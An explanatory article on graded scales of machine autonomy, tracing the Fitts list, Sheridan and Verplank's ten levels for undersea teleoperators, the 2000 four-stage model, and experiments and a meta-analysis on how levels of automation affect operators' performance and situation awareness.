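# Graded scales of machine autonomy, from undersea robots to AI agents

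## What a scale of machine autonomy grades

A scale of machine autonomy is a numbered list of levels that ranks machines by how much of a job they do without a person, usually from a fully manual machine to one that needs no person at all. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first scale to gain wide use, which had ten levels. Later scales include the Autonomous Control Levels for military drones, the ALFUS framework for unmanned systems in general, and the SAE levels, which carmakers and regulators use to classify driving automation. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed similar levels for AI models and for AI agents (software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools over many steps). A drone, a car and an AI agent that are all labeled "level 4" may have little else in common, because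 the scales grade different things.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine does a function that a person did or could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a narrower definition in *Automation* (2003), in which a device or system independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. The wider definition also covers jobs that nobody ever held. Spam filtering comes close, since a clerk could do it but hardly anyone ever employed one to.

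Autonomy is the extent to which a system pursues an assigned goal without human involvement. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, the control engineer Antsaklis (2020) defines autonomy only relative to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties in the system and its surroundings. A system is autonomous for those sets if it can reach all of the goals under all of the uncertainties without outside intervention. The definition includes uncertainty because, if nothing were uncertain, an engineer could program every move in advance.

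Antsaklis compares an airport train with a self-driving car in a city. Both carry people by themselves, so both are automation, but the car needs far more autonomy. The train runs on fixed rails that nobody is likely to cross, and mostly just the flow of passengers at each station varies. The car has to handle traffic lights, pedestrians, bad weather and drivers who change lanes without warning.

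The word also has a legal side. Antsaklis traces it to the Greek for "self" and "law", and glosses "autonomous" as having "the capability and authority for self-government". A system can easily have one without the other. A car may be capable of driving itself on a motorway while its maker still requires the driver to watch the road. An operator may also stop checking a system that still makes bad mistakes, which gives it more authority than its capability justifies. Antsaklis's formal definition covers only capability. Scales differ on which of the two they grade, and a reader who misses the difference can wrongly infer from a cautious rule that a machine is weak, or from a lax rule that it is capable.

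### Dividing a job between person and machine

The scales address an older problem, which specialists now call function allocation: deciding which parts of a job go to the person and which to the machine. Around 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a research plan on air traffic control, which Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote with nine other psychologists. They had to guess which work controllers and pilots would do in future and which work equipment would do. Their answer, in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), was two lists that together became known as the Fitts list.

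| People appeared better at | Machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
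| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one set of experiments, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, who took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. An autopilot would have responded much faster. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that other entries were little better than informed opinion. They also limited the comparison to "present-day machines", since nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

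Many readers ignored the hedge. Without it, the list is a design rule that gives the machine every function in the right-hand column and the person the rest. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects decades of objections to that rule. Among them are that some functions suit both parties about equally well, that others suit neither, and that the list has no place for a function that passes back and forth as the workload changes. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that anyone who describes people in terms that make them comparable to machines has already described how to replace them. Fitts had anticipated this argument in 1962, when he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it as well or better. By that reasoning, a gap in the machine column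 reflected ignorance of psychology. He also called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made probably the most damaging objection. They argued that a designer can't swap a machine in for a person and leave everything else as it was, because automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou concede much of this but defend the list as a theory of what engineers do automate. They add that its rivals, which treat person and machine as a team, don't specify whether to automate a given function. Their defence is fair if the list is meant as a description, but it does little to help a designer decide what to automate.

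The two columns of the Fitts list have no place for a computer that proposes a new heading for an aircraft and waits for the controller to accept or refuse it. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan wrote that the list is obviously out of date, and that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Levels let a designer ask how much of a function to hand over, as well as whether to hand it over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) framed the design problem as which functions to automate and to what extent.

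### Supervisory control and the loop

Once computers could run machinery directly, arrangements that fell between the two columns appeared. In one of these, supervisory control, a person sets goals for the computer running a machine, monitors it, and sometimes takes over. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the computer reads the machine's sensors and adjusts its controls. In the outer loop, the person reads the computer's displays and gives it new instructions. An airline pilot who enters an altitude and lets the autopilot move the control surfaces is working in the outer loop.

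Sheridan gave the supervisor six tasks: to plan, to teach the computer what to do, to monitor it, to notice when it has failed or finished, to intervene, and to learn from the experience. He also pointed out that one supervisor's station may coordinate many automatic subsystems, so the person must divide their attention among them. He still found the proper human role hard to settle. In a text that the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) hosts, he wrote that there is no single model of supervisory control, only many models that apply to one task or another.

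Engineers and lawyers often reduce all this to three labels. A human is *in* the loop when the machine waits for that person to act or approve before it continues. A human is *on* the loop when the machine acts without waiting, but the person watches and can step in. A human is *out of* the loop when the machine acts and nobody can step in. Usage varies in borderline cases, and the labels don't show how long the watcher has to react or how much the watcher knows.

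Fitts and colleagues had sketched a similar gradation in 1951 without the vocabulary. They described four possible control systems, which they distinguished by the degree of human participation:

1. fully automatic control, with no human operators;
2. automatic control with a human monitor, who takes over in an emergency;
3. semi-automatic control, in which people routinely perform certain critical functions;
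4. control mainly by people, with better displays, computers and communications to help them.

In later terminology, people are out of the loop in the first system, on the loop in the second, and in the loop in the other two.

The group distrusted the second system most. People who must watch for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Waking them with an alarm would not be enough, because a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without knowing the current and very recent traffic. Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who is officially on the loop, supervising the machine, can still lose track of what is happening. Fitts and colleagues proposed that machines monitor people instead, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris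 Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute the claim that people are such poor monitors, and wrote in the foreword that experiments could settle it.

### What kind of number a level is

A level is a number, but whether arithmetic on levels means anything depends on how people assigned the numbers. The Harvard psychologist Stevens explained this in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), after a British scientific committee had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure a sensation. He sorted scales into four types by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

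| Type | What the numbers convey | Stevens's example | Changes that do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Numbers on football players | Any exchange of one label for another |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Any renumbering that keeps the order |
| Interval | Order and equal distances | Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
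| Ratio | All of these, with a true zero | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Autonomy levels are usually ordinal. Level 8 is above level 2, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 7 to 8. Comparisons of average levels can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose raters grade two drones, function by function, on a ten-level scale. Drone A gets level 8 for flying itself and level 2 for choosing its route, while drone B gets level 5 for both, so each averages 5. Replacing the level numbers with their squares or square roots keeps the order, so by Stevens's test either renumbering is as good as the original. But drone A has the higher average with squares, and drone B has the higher average with square roots.

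| Numbering | Average for drone A | Average for drone B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Squares | (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 | 25 | Drone A |
| Square roots | (1.41 + 2.83) / 2 = 2.12 | 2.24 | Drone B |

Whether drone A ties with drone B, beats it or trails it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbering. The "5" is also false as a description of drone A. Its operator picks the route nearly unaided, then barely touches the controls, and never shares a function in the way that level 5 on such a scale would describe. Quoting both ratings avoids the problem, as does quoting only the lower one, which remains the lower one under any renumbering that keeps the order.

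Stevens himself granted that psychologists often average ordinal scores and get fruitful results, and he said the size of the error depends on how unequal the steps are. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his four types as a guide to which statistics to compute. Their objection matters for data analysis in general, but it does not justify averaging levels 2 and 8, because nobody knows how far apart the levels are.

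Antsaklis tries to go beyond an ordering by defining the level of autonomy as a measure of the set of goals multiplied by a measure of the set of uncertainties. Comparing systems by this product requires something close to a ratio scale for both factors, because shifting the zero of either one can change which system ranks higher. For the uncertainties he suggests entropy, a mathematical measure of how unpredictable something is. It is much harder to find a unit that puts "carry passengers to the next station" and "hold this speed" on one scale of goals. Part of his proposal needs no units: if two systems reach the same goals and one copes with every uncertainty the other does and more, that one is more autonomous. Many pairs of machines have different goals, though, and this test cannot rank them.

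### Four questions for any scale

Two scales with similar wording can differ in ways that matter a great deal to people who rely on the ratings. Four questions reveal these differences.

1. What unit does the rater score? It may be a single decision, a function, a whole vehicle or a mission. A rater who scores functions can give drone A an 8 and a 2, while one who must score the vehicle has to choose or blend.
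2. Do the levels describe the machine's ability or the person's role? Tests can establish an ability. A role depends on what designers, employers or the law require of the person, and they can change it overnight without touching the machine.
3. What must the person do at the middle levels, the steps at which person and machine both hold part of the job? A scale may leave the person with real work, or with the long, idle watch that worried Fitts and colleagues.
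4. What do people use the number for? A rough order is enough for describing machines. Designers need guidance on which level to choose, and a buyer needs a rating that two rival suppliers would have to accept. Lawmakers want to know who answers for an accident, and a marketing department has an obvious interest in the higher number.

The four-step scale that Fitts and colleagues published in 1951 grades an entire air traffic control system by the part people play in it. In the two middle steps, people either monitor or perform the critical functions, which Fitts and colleagues treated as very different jobs. They used the steps to plan research, which would need to cover monitoring if people became monitors, and reasoning, judgment and decision making if people kept the critical functions. They numbered full automation as 1, so their scale runs in the opposite direction from the SAE levels,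 and they stated that they did not mean to present all four systems as equally feasible or desirable.

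## Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation (1978)

The ten levels began as one table in a study of underwater robots. Between March 1977 and June 1978, the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at MIT reviewed how people control teleoperators, which are remotely operated machines with sensors and often mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) published the results in 188 pages. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* covers undersea tasks, sensors, communication links, programming languages for mechanical arms, and the performance of human operators.

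### Why undersea robots needed intermediate steps

In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while marking the bomb, and its crew kept their distance after it worked loose. A remotely operated vehicle, the CURV, then attached the lines and raised the bomb. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979), a report from the same laboratory on a computer-controlled arm, opens with this episode and then describes the danger of sending people underwater. It cites accounts of 39 emergencies in 22 submersibles that endangered or killed people, and high death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea.

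Remote vehicles kept people out of danger, but they were slow. Brooks and Sheridan estimated that divers worked about four times as fast as either crewed or remote machines with arms. For a welding job, remote vehicles cost the least per hour on the bottom at depths beyond about 40 metres, but that saving can disappear if the job takes four times as long.

Communication was a further problem. A cable to the surface carried good pictures, but its weight and drag hindered a vehicle working at great depth. A vehicle without a cable had to use sound. By Brooks and Sheridan's figures, sound takes one second to climb 1,600 metres, and a coarse picture of 128 by 128 pixels takes another two seconds to arrive. An operator who reacted instantly would therefore send a command three seconds after the event, and the arm would receive it one second later. Experiments on remote arms for use in space had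 already shown that a delay could make a task take four or more times as long.

The obvious remedy was to let the vehicle work alone, but the computers of the time were not capable enough. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank wrote that automatic control of vehicles without a cable was limited to simple preprogrammed routes and homing on a target. Many undersea tasks also differ each time, so a fixed program can't do them. Sheridan and Verplank granted that fully autonomous robots might have some appeal, but wrote that neither the devices nor the understanding to build them existed. Failures at sea were also expensive, which was a reason to design conservatively.

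Sheridan and Verplank proposed adding modest computer help to remotely operated machines while people continued to handle sensing, memory and decisions, at least for higher-level planning. The levels gave them a way to describe such mixtures of human and computer control. They wrote that improved computers would take over some human functions but put greater demands on others, and that the need for good interaction between people and computers would grow.

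### Sharing and trading control

The two engineers also distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to divide the work. The person and the computer share control when both work on the same task at the same time. They trade control when one hands the task over completely to the other, and an operator who intervenes is taking it back from the computer. When sharing, the computer can relieve the person by making the work easier, or extend the person by achieving more than the person could alone. When trading, it can back the person up in case they fail, or replace them. Sheridan and Verplank acknowledged that they had no quantitative theory behind these categories, which they used mainly to think through which kinds of computer help to build.

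Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) gives everyday examples based on Sheridan's later version of the distinction. Power steering extends the driver's abilities, while a lane-keeping system that adds a little torque to the steering wheel relieves the driver of some of the work. Inagaki adds partitioning as a third kind of sharing, as when the driver steers and the computer holds the speed. Airline pilots trade control with the automation. They usually steer and manage altitude themselves at takeoff, often hand over both functions in cruise, and may take one back during descent.

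### The ten levels

The familiar short version of the scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person. The right-hand column below applies each level to choosing a remote vehicle's path around a rock.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a path around a rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The pilot finds a path and steers along it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen shows every passable path |
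| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one path, which the pilot can follow or ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The vehicle waits for the pilot to press a key |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The vehicle sets off after ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The vehicle goes around the rock and reports its path |
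| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The pilot must ask which path it took |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The vehicle reports when its computer judges this worthwhile |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The vehicle goes where its computer chooses |

At levels 2 to 4, the computer helps the person choose an action, and the person carries it out. From level 5 upward, the computer carries it out. If the person does nothing, the vehicle stays where it is at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

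### The original table

The 1978 table filled three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes what the short version left out. Beside the description of each level, the original had a column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. It used only a few functions: request options, get options, select an action, approve it, start it, and tell the person about it. An arrow could link the person's request for options to the computer's function of getting them, so each level was a small diagram of who depended on whom. The short version describes only what the computer does, so the reader has to infer the person's job.

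The original also started at a slightly different point from the short version, in which the person at level 1 has no computer at all. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the original's lowest levels as ones where the person does everything until the computer carries out the decision. Johnson and colleagues list the person's functions at level 1 as getting the options, selecting an action and starting it. The two accounts agree if starting an action meant ordering a computer-controlled arm to carry it out, which is probably what engineers working on such arms had in mind.

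In the 1978 description of level 6, the computer selects an action and informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", so the designer must allow enough time. The later short version gives the person a "restricted time to veto", which is much weaker because two seconds would qualify.

The difference matters on a slow link. Suppose a vehicle 1,600 metres down sends a notice with a picture and will act in five seconds. The full picture takes three seconds to reach the surface and a veto takes one second to travel down, so the operator has one second to study the picture and decide. This arrangement fits the short version of level 6, but it doesn't give the operator plenty of time.

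Johnson and colleagues added the reporting functions of level 8 to their version of level 6. Without those additions, the person requests options, requests that the computer select one, and approves the action. The computer gets the options, selects one and starts the action. Johnson and colleagues point out that neither column has a stop function, although the level requires the person to be able to stop the computer. The functions fit level 5 better, because the person approves the action before it starts. At level 6, the computer has to treat no response as approval, so it needs a clock and the person needs a stop button. The person also has to watch while the computer works, which a sequential diagram doesn't show.

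### Taking a nut off a bolt

SUPERMAN, a system that Thurston Brooks built for his master's thesis under Sheridan, had a clock's worth of such details worked out in hardware. It consisted of a mechanical arm, a computer and a control console in a laboratory. The operator could move the arm directly, with switches, a joystick or a "master" arm whose movements the working arm copied, or could string commands together by pressing buttons and then let the computer run them. Brooks and Sheridan give a program for removing a nut, which works like this:

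1. The operator places the hand of the arm on the nut and records the position.
2. The hand grips the nut with a set force and turns it half a turn.
3. The arm pulls back a short distance, in the direction that would take the nut off.
4. The computer checks how hard the nut resists. If the force exceeds a threshold that the operator has set, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm moves back, opens its jaws and repeats the cycle.
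5. If the force is below the threshold, the nut is free and the program ends with the nut in the hand.

The operator had to record the positions only once. On later runs the computer recalculated them from wherever the hand was at the start, so one program worked on nuts at any angle the arm could reach. But the computer couldn't find the nut. Brooks and Sheridan expected that image-processing systems would be too complicated, unreliable and expensive to do this for many years, so a person had to bring the hand to the nut.

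To rate the program on the ten levels, a rater has to pick a particular decision. One natural choice is whether to turn the nut again or end the program after each tug. That decision can fall at three different levels, depending on how the operator runs the program.

| Level | How the program runs | What the operator does after each tug |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One command at a time, a mode that SUPERMAN offered for testing | Presses a button before the arm makes each move |
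| 6 | A hypothetical variant that announces "nut still on, turning again" and waits ten seconds | Does nothing, or presses STOP in time |
| 7 | At normal speed, with a marker on the screen that moves through the commands | Watches the marker to see which branch the computer took |

All three rows have the same arm, commands and force sensor, and the computer is equally able to tell a loose nut from a tight one. The level therefore grades the person's role.

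The last row is also open to argument. Level 7 fits better than level 6 because the computer gave no notice before it chose, so the operator could interrupt a turn but had no set time in which to veto it. Someone might still rate it as level 6 because the operator could always stop the arm. During a normal run the operator could press STOP, pull on the control stick to take over, or hit a red panic button that cut the power.

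Taking control back was harder than the levels suggest. The master arm stayed frozen while the computer ran the working arm, so the two were usually in different positions at takeover. If the working arm had jumped to match the master, it could have hit something. SUPERMAN kept the offset and shrank it gradually, and the operator could speed this up with a button. Trading control, in the terms of 1978, therefore involved a transition that took time.

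Brooks tested the system on six jobs: fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, taking samples, operating a valve and digging. Even in the laboratory, with no delay and clear views, computer help could still improve performance compared with every form of manual control except a master arm that let the operator feel the forces on the working arm. A long acoustic delay should favour the computer more. The results suggest that the best level depends on the link and the controls as well as on how good the computer is.

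### How the short version replaced the original

Sheridan had condensed the table by 1992, and Inagaki reprints a ten-line list from Sheridan's work of that year. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a similar list in 2000, and later authors copied its wording. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* credits Sheridan and Verplank with the idea but adapts its list from the 2000 article. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman does much the same in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and even Johnson and colleagues, who went back to the original, print the later list as their summary. Authors probably use the later list because ten lines in a journal article are easier to find and reprint than three pages of a government report.

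Versions of the list that dropped the columns and arrows also dropped the table's title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", and a footnote that allowed for other variations. Researchers went on to apply the list to whole robots and whole teams. Sheridan later said that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* he also answered the complaint that the levels don't help a designer choose one, saying the original paper was never meant to do that.

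Sheridan's answer is fair for the 1978 report, where the levels describe the options open to a designer. It is a weaker defense of the 2000 article he co-wrote, which treated how much to automate as a design question.

### Where the ten levels break down

The scale rates one decision at a time, a restriction that is necessary but easy to forget. In the nut program, the computer chooses between turning and finishing at level 7, while the operator alone chooses which nut to remove, at level 1, so neither level describes the whole system. Johnson and colleagues make the same point with the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition for driverless vehicles. Some entries could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. They count as semiautonomous if the task is the whole course and as fully autonomous if it is following an empty road, and almost any machine would count as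 fully autonomous on a small enough task.

The list also mixes who works out the options (levels 2 to 4), consent (levels 5 and 6) and reporting (levels 7 to 9). Johnson and colleagues object that the model lumps reasoning, deciding and acting together, and that it mixes doing the task with coordinating about it. This makes the order of the levels doubtful. At level 3 the computer shows the person only a few options. A pilot in murky water who has no other view of the seabed can't know which paths it left out, so the computer may have effectively made the choice before the pilot sees the options. A pilot at level 6 with a clear camera picture and ample time could have more control in practice than the pilot at level 3.

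The same level can cover very different situations. When the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) predicts an aircraft collision, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki places this at level 4, since the computer suggests one action and the pilots carry it out. He also places an expert system that displays its single most likely diagnosis at level 4. But pilots are supposed to begin the TCAS manoeuvre within five seconds and may disregard the advice only when they are certain it is wrong, while someone reading a diagnosis may have hours to question it. The levels don't account for time pressure or rules about when to follow advice.

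Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports to the person afterwards. In all three the computer chooses and acts without asking, so changing a display setting is enough to move a machine from one level to another. A higher level doesn't clearly leave the person worse informed. At level 8 an operator who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask about it, while at level 9 a computer with good judgment would report the problem unprompted. Reporting can also vary independently of how the computer chooses and acts. A computer might wait for approval, as at level 5, and then report the result only if asked, as at level 8. Johnson and colleagues built such a mixture by attaching the reporting functions of level 8 to level 6. The original footnote left room for combinations like this, which suggests that Sheridan and Verplank had noticed the problem.

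The scale has no level for some arrangements, including two that the same laboratory had described or built. The ten levels follow a decision from options to action to report, so they can't easily represent sharing, where both parties act at once. A lane-keeping system that nudges the wheel while the driver steers is neither suggesting nor taking over. In the scale, the person also starts the process, since only the human could request options in the original table. In SUPERMAN, the computer could start it. If the arm met too much force, the computer backed it off, sounded an alarm and waited for the operator to decide whether to continue. The scale has no level for a machine that stops and asks for help when it gets into trouble, although this is one of the more useful kinds of automation.

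Shneiderman calls the list "mind-limiting" because its single line implies that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes rating the two separately and aiming for high scores on both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already split the scale differently in 2000, rating four stages of a task separately. Researchers were still arguing over the value of levels in 2018. SUPERMAN partly supports Shneiderman, since the computer did all the turning and pulling while the operator kept a STOP button and a way to take over. But over a slow acoustic link, a stop command would reach the arm some seconds after the mistake.

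## The four-stage model of 2000 and the experiments on levels of automation

The ten levels cover a single decision, but a job also involves gathering and interpreting information beforehand and acting afterwards. A computer may do some of this work almost alone and leave the rest to a person. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a job into these four types of function and assigned a level to each, so a system's rating became a profile of four levels instead of one number. Specialists call this the four-stage model because the types roughly follow the stages by which a person perceives, thinks and acts.

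| Type of function | Air traffic control with little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The controller searches the radar screen for relevant aircraft | The computer filters out aircraft that don't matter |
| Information analysis | The controller estimates where two aircraft will be in ten minutes | The computer predicts both paths and marks a conflict |
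| Decision and action selection | The controller thinks of a new heading | The computer picks the heading |
| Action implementation | The controller radios the pilot | The computer transmits the instruction |

The wording of the ten levels fits only the third row. The other rows use a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. Levels in different rows can vary independently. For example, hospital software may diagnose a patient without help while a physician chooses the treatment, or it may choose the treatment automatically after a physician makes the diagnosis.

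### A profile for air traffic control

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the model to future air traffic control. They recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, as long as the equipment proved reliable. They thought high automation of decisions could suit low-risk situations, but that in all others the computer should at most suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 of the ten. If designers gave a computer more authority over risky decisions, the controller should keep some part in carrying them out, since that is the last chance to catch a wrong one.

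To reach such a profile, a designer takes one type of function at a time, picks a tentative level, and checks what that level would do to the people involved. These human effects are the primary criteria:

- mental workload;
- situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next;
- complacency, which here means checking a machine too little because it usually works;
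- loss of skill.

Secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, then narrow the choice. Suppose experiments showed that a person working with a computer at level 4 does better than a person alone, and that performance falls above level 6. The primary criteria would leave levels 4 to 6, and a designer who expected errors to have serious consequences might choose 4.

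This gives designers more guidance than the 1978 table did, but it works only if they know how each level affects people. By 2000, few experiments had compared levels with one another, and most had compared a manual task with an automated one.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Much of the worry about automation's effects on people goes back to process plants, where operators supervise chemical or power production from a control room. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable still leaves that operator every task the designer can't automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually including the hardest one, taking over when something goes wrong.

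Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, so someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become inexperienced again. That operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. The process is also probably behaving abnormally by the time they take over, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

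Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this.

Having a person monitor the machine doesn't solve the problem. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

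Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She argued that designers should make automation fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too big to correct. Failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, and designers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

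Bainbridge argued from plant studies and other people's experiments, but in 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran an experiment comparing levels of automation. Students made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, software that recommends choices by applying stored rules. The experimenters varied how much control the students kept, then made the system fail. Those who had relied on automation then took longer to decide, and slow decisions were associated with poor situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. They favoured intermediate levels of automation because students who kept some control lost less awareness.

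The difference between their explanation and Bainbridge's matters to designers because simulator practice helps operators whose skills have faded, but not operators who don't know what the plant has been doing that day. Skills also take weeks or years to fade, while an hour of passive watching can leave a person unaware of the current situation.

### Ten levels in a laboratory task

Endsley and David Kaber then ran a more detailed test, which they reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a control task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels.

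| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
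| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Unlike the short version of the 1978 list, the table shows what the person does at each level, but its order is open to question in three places. From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but loses part of the implementation. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating options but loses its share in selecting one. From level 7 to level 8, it takes over selection but no longer generates the options alone. Whether the higher level is more automated in these cases depends on which function the rater considers more important.

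Thirty people worked on a simulated task in which the situation kept changing, at various levels of automation. Several times the automation failed and they had to continue without it. The results differed by function:

- Performance improved most when the computer implemented the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people who had not been implementing actions themselves recovered worse.
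- When person and computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone.
- When the computer selected the option, workload was lower and situation awareness higher, but performance improved only slightly.

These findings make it hard to recommend the middle levels as a group. Levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 all include joint option generation, which harmed performance. People probably lost time comparing their own ideas with the computer's. Bainbridge described a similar problem in an earlier study, where operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their work. Awareness improved when the computer made the choice, which counts against a simple link between awareness and control. A person who doesn't have to choose may have more time to look around.

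In 2000 Kaber, Bilge Onal and Endsley moved to a simulated telerobot, a remotely operated machine much like those Sheridan and Verplank had studied, and measured normal work and failures separately. Their results can be summarized with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rank orders agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). As the level of automation rose, performance in normal work tended to rise (tau +0.32), but performance after a failure tended to fall (−0.41). Workload and situation awareness showed a stronger tendency to fall (−0.78 and −0.63).

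The telerobot operators lost awareness as automation increased, while the participants in the 1999 task were more aware when the computer selected the options. The experiments shared two authors and used similar levels of automation, so the difference probably comes from the task or the display. A designer working on a different task could not tell from these results which pattern to expect.

### Eighteen experiments combined

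In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for a general pattern by combining the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined degree as a combination of the type of function and the level, so automating a later stage, automating at a higher level or automating more stages all raised the degree. They predicted that more automation would bring better results while it works and worse results when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

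A combined degree can't rank every pair of systems. If one system has highly automated analysis and another has slightly automated decisions, it isn't clear which is more automated. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that ranking such a pair would require an interval or ratio scale, which nobody had, and reported that none of the 18 experiments involved one.

They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated tau between the two rankings. Conditions whose results did not differ significantly received tied ranks. If an experiment has three conditions and only the most automated one did significantly better, two of the three possible pairs are in the predicted order and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. This value recurs in their results. It would be the same whether the best condition was better by 5 percent or by 50 percent, so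 tau measures how consistent the direction of an effect is but not its size.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

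All the averages point in the predicted direction, but the evidence is much stronger for the benefits in normal work than for the harm after failures. The tests are one-tailed, so they count only evidence in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, which count evidence in both directions, only the first row would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. The printed p-value for workload also looks too low, because a test statistic of −1.28 across 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11. In the meta-analysis, Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment counts as showing a strong rise in workload with automation (tau +0.80), though they had reported lower workload when the computer selected options. Ranking all the conditions on a single scale may have hidden the effect of automating one function.

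The experiments also disagree. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five, did not change in four, and rose in two.

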